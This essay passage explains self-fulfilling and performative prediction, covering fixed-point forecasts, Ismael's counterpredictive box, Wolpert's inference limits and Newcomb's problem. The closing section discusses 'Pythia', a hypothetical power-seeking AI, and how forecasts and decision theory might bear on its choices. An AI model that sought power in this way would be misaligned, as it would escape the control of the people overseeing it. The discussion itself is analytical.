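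X still accounts for part of this. Having her choose P by tossing a coin isolates the rest. She then knows nothing about the outcome, but she is still right in 75% of rounds. By Ay and Polani's measure, 0.19 bits flow from the forecast to the outcome. The flow in the other direction is 0, as it was before anybody listened to her.

When she goes back to using her instrument, X matches the outcome in 90% of rounds, so her forecast is now more accurate than the data she computed it from. The data-processing inequality rules this out only if nothing else connects the forecast with the outcome, and here her announcement does. In the original model, a success rate above 90% would have suggested that she had another source of information, but here it shows only that people act on what she says.

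Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call these two ways of being right learning and steering. The forecaster with the instrument would be wrong in 18% of rounds if nobody listened, and steering halves that to 9%. Steering also halves the coin-tosser's errors, from 50% to 25%, although she has learned nothing. A video site both learns and steers when it predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently. Its success rate alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

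King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, define a self-fulfilling prophecy as, roughly, a prediction that makes itself true. A forecast can also make itself false. If a traffic service reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

### A forecast that survives its own announcement

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting is impossible because reactions to any forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate the forecast.

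To see why this doesn't follow, suppose that a newspaper forecasts that a share f of voters will turn out at an election, and that people are keener to vote when they expect others to. Let the actual turnout be

R(f) = 0.3 + 0.5 · f.

A forecast of 40% produces a turnout of 50%, and a forecast of 80% produces a turnout of 70%. Only a forecast of 60% comes true, because f = 0.6 is the only solution to f = 0.3 + 0.5 · f.

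*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses a rule of the same form for the probability of an event:

α · f + (1 − α) · p.

Here p is the probability if the forecast has no effect, and α, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the forecast moves the probability toward the forecast value. In the turnout rule, α is 0.5 and p is 0.6. If α is 1, every forecast of the probability is correct, so a perfect record is no evidence that the forecaster knows anything.

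A value that a function leaves unchanged, like 60% here, is a fixed point. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani asked when a public prediction of prices can still come true after people react to it. In the same year, Herbert Simon studied the problem in elections, where a forecast may lead voters to favor the expected winner or the underdog. All three concluded that a correct public prediction exists if the outcome is bounded and changes continuously, without jumps, as the forecast changes.

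The proof is short for a single quantity such as turnout. Turnout must lie between 0 and 1, so R(f) − f is at least zero when f = 0 and at most zero when f = 1. If R is continuous, then R(f) − f must equal zero for some f from 0 to 1, which means R(f) = f there. For several quantities at once, such as the prices of many goods, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

There may be more than one fixed point. Suppose that when people expect a share f of a bank's customers to withdraw their savings, the share who do so is 3f² − 2f³. The fixed points are 0, ½ and 1. A forecast of 40% leads to withdrawals of 35%, and if each new forecast repeats the latest result, withdrawals fall toward zero. A forecast of 60% leads to withdrawals of 65%, and the same procedure pushes them toward 100%, even though the bank's loans and reserves are the same in both cases.

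Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, uses "trackers" for people who do what they expect others to do, as in bank runs, and "hermits" for people who do the opposite, as in traffic jams. He finds that if everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, she can publish a correct forecast even when no correct private forecast is possible, because publishing it settles what people expect.

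### Finding the fixed point

The newspaper can't locate the fixed point just from the proof that one exists. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know the whole function R, including how far people will believe her. If they become more sceptical, R changes, and usually so does the correct forecast.

She might use trial and error, announcing the turnout of the last election as her forecast for the next. If she starts from 40%, she gets 50%, then 55%, then 57.5%. The error halves each time because turnout moves by only half as much as the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out a similar theorem for machine-learned models that are repeatedly retrained on data their own predictions have influenced. The process settles if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error meets certain conditions. The final model is the best one for the data it helped to produce,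 though a different model, with different effects, might have made smaller errors. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber.

Trial and error fails when people react more strongly to the forecast. Suppose half the drivers take the coast road if the forecast is 50%, but each extra percentage point in the forecast puts off another 2% of drivers. A forecast of 51% then produces 48%, a forecast of 48% produces 54%, and a forecast of 54% produces 42%. 50% is still a fixed point, but each new forecast is further from it.

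Elections can have the same problem in a milder form. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* includes a model in which a confident forecast makes the race closer, perhaps because the favourite's supporters stay at home. The new chance of winning is

ψ · 0.5 + (1 − ψ) · p, where ψ = 4(f − 0.5)².

If a candidate has a 90% chance of winning and the forecaster announces it, the chance drops to 64%. Announcing 64% raises it to 87%. The forecast that stays accurate once announced is about 78%. If the forecaster keeps announcing the updated chance, the forecasts slowly approach 78%, alternating above and below it.

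Critics have mostly attacked the continuity condition. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) mentions authors who think continuous reactions are unrealistic and the result therefore rarely applies. Without continuity, there may be no correct forecast, as when turnout is 70% if the forecast is below 50% but 40% if the forecast is 50% or more. Others object that voters come in whole numbers, so R moves in steps. This objection matters much less, because if adding one voter to the forecast never changes turnout by more than one voter, some forecast will be right to within one vote. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a more serious limit in a model of markets under uncertainty. Unless the forecast uses a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

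So Morgenstern was wrong that a public forecast must invalidate itself, but the theorem doesn't make forecasting easy. The newspaper has to solve the equation f = R(f), which sets the forecast equal to the outcome, before election day, using what it knows about how its readers react. The election therefore doesn't influence the earlier forecast, even though the forecast and the outcome seem to determine each other in the equation.

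### A box that does the opposite

Some reactions leave no correct forecast. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. Anyone can type in a forecast of which light it will flash next, and the box then flashes the other one.

The box allows only two forecasts, so the fixed-point theorem doesn't apply. Allowing probabilities helps only if the box's chance of flashing green changes gradually with the forecast. If the box flashes green with probability 1 − f when the forecast for green is f, a forecast of 50% is correct. If it always flashes green for forecasts below 50% and red otherwise, every forecast is wrong.

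Such a box needs only a few lines of deterministic code, yet it seems to conflict with determinism. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all of nature's forces and the positions of all its parts, and could calculate the whole future. If determinism is true, such an intellect should be able to work out which light will flash, but if it has to type in its answer first, the answer will be wrong.

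Ismael's solution is that determinism doesn't make such an intellect possible inside the world. However many past events the intellect knows about, the laws also allow a history with all of those events and one more, such as a stray rock flying toward the box. The known events determine the next flash only if no other event affects it, and nobody inside the world can establish that.

Relativity makes the obstacle harder to overcome. To calculate exactly what will happen in Soria an hour from now, someone would need to know the present state of everything within a light-hour, about a billion kilometres. No signal travels faster than light, so news from the edge of that region takes the whole hour to arrive. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2023), in *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences*, illustrate this with a Larry Niven story in which the core of the galaxy has exploded and deadly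 radiation is on its way to Earth. The radiation travels as fast as any news of it, so the sky will look normal until the radiation arrives.

Ismael distinguishes information *about* the future, which people derive from the past using laws, from information *from* the future, which nobody could derive that way. She argues that in relativity, complete information about the state of the universe is, in a subtle way, information from the future. Astronomers can forecast eclipses without it, using a very incomplete list of events, because hardly anything missing from the list could move the Moon.

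The other half of her analysis concerns the forecaster's own influence. Even with all the other data, she can't calculate what the box will do without knowing what she will type. Once she works that out, the box's response makes it the wrong thing to type. A bystander who watches her type "green" can easily predict a red flash, and so can she if she types "green" without believing it. So nobody can give the box a correct forecast, but someone can still have one, and this doesn't show that the box's behaviour is undetermined.

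*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) reduces puzzles of this kind to three assumptions that can't all be true: one process accurately predicts every process, another always does the opposite of any prediction it receives, and the second receives the first's prediction of what it will do.

Some questions, by contrast, can't be answered wrongly. A computer can't correctly answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the next answer on its screen will be "no", but when asked what the next answer on its screen will be, it is right whatever it displays. Ismael thinks that making a decision is like answering the second question, because whatever someone decides, she is right that she has decided it. So an agent doesn't have to forecast her decision before she makes it. She can treat it as open and forecast what would follow from each option.

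Defenders of the time-travel phrase sometimes instead describe a decision as a search for a fixed point, meaning a forecast that still holds once the person acts on it. A man who sees a ball flying at his face can't settle on the forecast that it will hit him, because that forecast makes him raise his hand. He can settle on the forecast that he will catch it. But he could reach the same result by comparing what would happen with his hand up and with his hand down, so the stability of his final forecast doesn't show that the catch caused the forecast.

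### How much the box proves

Ismael uses limits like these to explain why the future seems open to us. In a commentary on Ismael's paper, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller accept that the limits exist but doubt that they explain so much. People have never had the senses, memory or computing power to predict the world in detail, even from the data within their reach. If unpredictability makes the future seem open, these practical limits are enough to explain why, and the fact that perfect prediction is also impossible in principle adds little.

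They also point out that people often predict their own decisions quite well. In their example, Pippa works in Michigan and is considering a job in Hong Kong. While she weighs a lot of information about the two jobs, her friend Janet is sure Pippa will stay. During a tea break, Pippa also predicts that she will stay. She then resumes deliberating and decides to stay. Her prediction was correct because, like Janet's, it did not influence her deliberation.

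This limits the lesson of the box, because forecasting one's own decision is a problem only if the decision responds to the forecast. If Pippa had been contrary enough to go to Hong Kong just to prove herself wrong, she couldn't have made the prediction so calmly.

### Two forecasters who forecast each other

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves limits on prediction without assuming anything about the laws of physics. Wolpert says these limits show, in a limited sense, that Laplace was wrong even about a universe without chaos or quantum mechanics.

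Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a simpler version. Let u stand for a complete possible history of the universe. An inference device has a setup S(u), which includes the question that somebody puts to it, and an answer A(u), which is yes or no. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can have, there is a setup s that guarantees the right answer. That is, in every possible history where S(u) = s,

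A(u) = yes exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

The definition covers observation and memory as well as prediction, because it doesn't mention when the answer comes.

No device can infer the opposite of its own answer, since it would have to say yes exactly when it says no. Nor can two devices both infer each other's answers correctly in every case. Suppose Ada and Ben each have a device, and each can ask either "Will the other device say yes?" or "Will the other device say no?" If Ada asks whether Ben's will say yes and Ben asks whether Ada's will say no, Ada's device is right only if the two answers are the same, and Ben's is right only if they are different, so one device must be wrong.

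The theorem assumes that any setup of one device can occur together with any setup of the other. If something always prevented Ada and Ben from asking clashing questions, both devices could be right every time. The theorem also concerns correctness that is guaranteed in every possible history. It allows Ada's device to infer Ben's, as long as his doesn't also infer hers.

If Ada and Ben choose their questions by tossing coins, the questions clash half the time, and exactly one device is wrong in each clash. If Ada's device is always right, Ben's can be right at most half the time, which is no better than guessing. Wolpert notes that his limits would hold even for devices that were more powerful than any ordinary computer or could send signals faster than light.

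### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the event to forecast is a decision. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A woman faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. She may take only the opaque box or take both. Yesterday a predictor, often called Omega, forecast her choice. If Omega expected her to take only the opaque box, it put $1 million inside. Otherwise it left the box empty. Omega is almost always right.

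| | Omega expected one box | Omega expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Omega's forecast and her decision can be correlated in the ordinary way, through a common cause. Omega's calculation yesterday started from habits of thought she already had, and her decision today comes from the same habits, which act like X in the three-bit model. If Omega simulated her reasoning exactly, the forecast and the decision are also two runs of one function, like the two pi programs.

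Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. Nothing she does now can change whether the money is in the box. If p is the probability that the box is full, taking only that box is worth p · $1,000,000 on average. Taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so on this theory she should take both.

Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect once she learns that she has done it. Suppose Omega predicts correctly for 82% of the people who take one box and 82% of those who take both. Taking one box then has an expected value of 0.82 × $1,000,000 = $820,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.18 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $181,000. The theory therefore advises her to take one box, as it does whenever Omega is right more than 50.05% of the time.

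Functional decision theory chooses the best output of the function that her decision and Omega's simulation both compute. She gets $1 million if the output is "one box" and $1,000 if it is "both", so this theory also recommends taking one. It relies on subjunctive dependence rather than correlation as such. Suppose Omega doesn't model her reasoning but tests for a gene that is common in people who take one box. Like an astronomer's forecast from the Saros cycle, Omega's forecast then doesn't depend on the function she computes, so functional decision theory recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory still recommends taking one, unless, given what she already knows, her choice is no further evidence about the gene.

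Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or both. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 31% favoured both, 21% favoured one, and the rest chose some other answer.

### Whether a choice can control the past

Some philosophers who favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem argue that people can control events they have no causal influence on, including past ones. In their first example, two copies of a deterministic program run in distant rooms with identical inputs. Each copy can either send the other $1 million or take $1,000 for itself, and its only goal is to maximise its own money.

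A causal decision theorist advises each copy to take the $1,000, because its choice has no causal effect on the other's. Both then end up with $1,000. If each had sent the money, both would have had $1 million. The copies can't make different choices, so these are the only two possible results. If one copy writes a message on its whiteboard, the same message appears on the other's. On one view, each copy therefore has a kind of control over the other's whiteboard, though no signal passes between the rooms.

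The same argument works across time. Suppose somebody saves the program's state on Monday, along with the inputs it will receive, and locks a copy in a vault. On Friday the program makes its choice. Somebody then runs the saved copy, and it makes the same choice. So the program's choice on Friday settled what the state saved on Monday would lead to. Nothing in the vault changed, but supporters of this view say that in a deterministic world nobody can change the future in that sense either, since there is only one. If people still control their own futures by choosing, they say, the program controls this fact about Monday's state too.

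Causal theorists reply that correlation isn't control. The copies match because somebody copied one from the other. If an engineer forces the program to take the $1,000 on Friday, the copy in the vault won't do the same. And if somebody grabs the woman's hand and makes her take both boxes, the contents of the opaque box don't change. By this test, no information flows from the choice to the box.

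Causal theorists add that a friend who could see into the opaque box would tell the chooser to take both boxes, whatever he saw inside. People who take one box do end up richer, but causal theorists attribute this to the predictor, Omega, which offered them a better pair of options. They can also agree that the chooser should have made herself a one-boxer *before* Omega made its forecast, because that would have caused the opaque box to be full.

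Their opponents answer that forcing her hand replaces her decision instead of changing it, so it doesn't show what depends on the decision. They also object that the causal calculation for the two copies includes cases where one sends the money and the other doesn't, which can't happen. The two sides disagree about what to hold fixed in the thought "if I chose differently". Causal theorists hold fixed everything the act doesn't cause. Functional decision theory changes the function's output wherever it is computed, so it needs an account of impossible suppositions, which nobody has yet supplied.

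Either way, Omega gets no information from the future. If the woman had died in the night, the boxes would have contained the same amounts in the morning. The argument for control of the past is about how to choose when somebody has already made a good forecast of the choice. If it is right, a past forecast depends, in a practical sense, on a present decision. But this dependence can't give Omega any information that yesterday's evidence didn't already contain.

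### When the agent can simulate the predictor

Garrabrant tells Filan that Newcomb's problem need not contain a loop, even though the decision determines the forecast, the forecast determines what goes in the box, and the decision is about the box. If Omega predicts perfectly, he would treat what the chooser does as a single variable that affects both how the boxes are filled and the choice between them. He says the problem looks circular only because logical time and physical time seem to go in different directions.

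He thinks real loops arise if the woman can also partly simulate Omega. She could then work out what Omega predicts she will do and do the opposite, like the box with two lights. Ismael notes that the philosopher Michael Scriven considered a device like this in 1965. It calculates the forecast itself from the same data the forecaster uses, so nobody has to show it the forecast. Whether it succeeds depends on which of them finishes first.

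Omega also faces an infinite regress. To predict her in full detail, it has to simulate her simulation of Omega, which contains a simulation of her, and so on. Garrabrant observes that any prediction of her that she can examine has to fit inside her own computation, so it must leave some of that computation out. As in the game of Go, he puts the coarse version first in logical time, which removes the circularity from the description. The prediction can still be wrong, because she can read it and do the opposite.

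### Pythia as a self-fulfilling prophecy

Writers who warn that competition will produce Pythia, a power-seeking intelligence, call it a self-fulfilling prophecy that reaches back through time. *An introduction to neo-fatalism* treats self-fulfilling prophecies, retrocausality and "hyperstition" (fictions that become real because people act on them) as expressions of one attitude to the future. On this view, the future and the present constantly interact, and fate works through self-fulfilling prophecies.

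A forecast of Pythia could help produce it. Suppose investors read that somebody will build an enormously powerful machine within ten years. Each would rather own it than let a rival own it, so they pay for chips and researchers, and the machine arrives sooner than it otherwise would. The forecast leads to the investment and the investment speeds up the machine, so every cause comes before its effect.

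We can test this account with the two interventions from the eclipse example. If somebody convinces the investors that the machine is impossible, they stop paying for it, and it may never exist. If their forecast stays the same but an obstacle that nobody has noticed will prevent the machine from ever working, they spend just as much this year. Like the alchemists, the investors act on a present belief, whether or not what they believe in will ever exist.

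Pythia would be part of a causal loop only if the machine itself helped cause the forecast. Philosophers of time travel generally agree that causal loops are logically possible, as Rennick (2021) notes in a study of loops that involve knowledge or beliefs about the future. But people who forecast Pythia today base their forecasts on existing machines, markets and arguments about power, all of which are available whether or not Pythia ever arrives.

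A self-fulfilling prophecy is not necessarily inevitable either. In the bank example, either a calm forecast or an alarming one could fulfil itself, depending on what people believed at the start. If a race to build Pythia works in the same way, a widely believed forecast of restraint might also come true. The writers who warn of Pythia hope for some stable alternative, so they don't treat the prophecy as settled.

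If people today could calculate Pythia's decisions accurately and acted on the results, they would be in Omega's position in Newcomb's problem, and Pythia would be in the position of the woman with the boxes. By the time it chose, though, Pythia would probably have records of what they had done. Evidential decision theory then gives it no reason to choose as if it could affect them, because its choice would give it no new evidence about what they did. Functional decision theory might still give it a reason. For that reason to apply, people would first have to work out the particular choices of a mind far more capable than their own, not just expect it to seek power. If they miscalculated, they would act on the wrong answer, and Pythia could do nothing to correct them.
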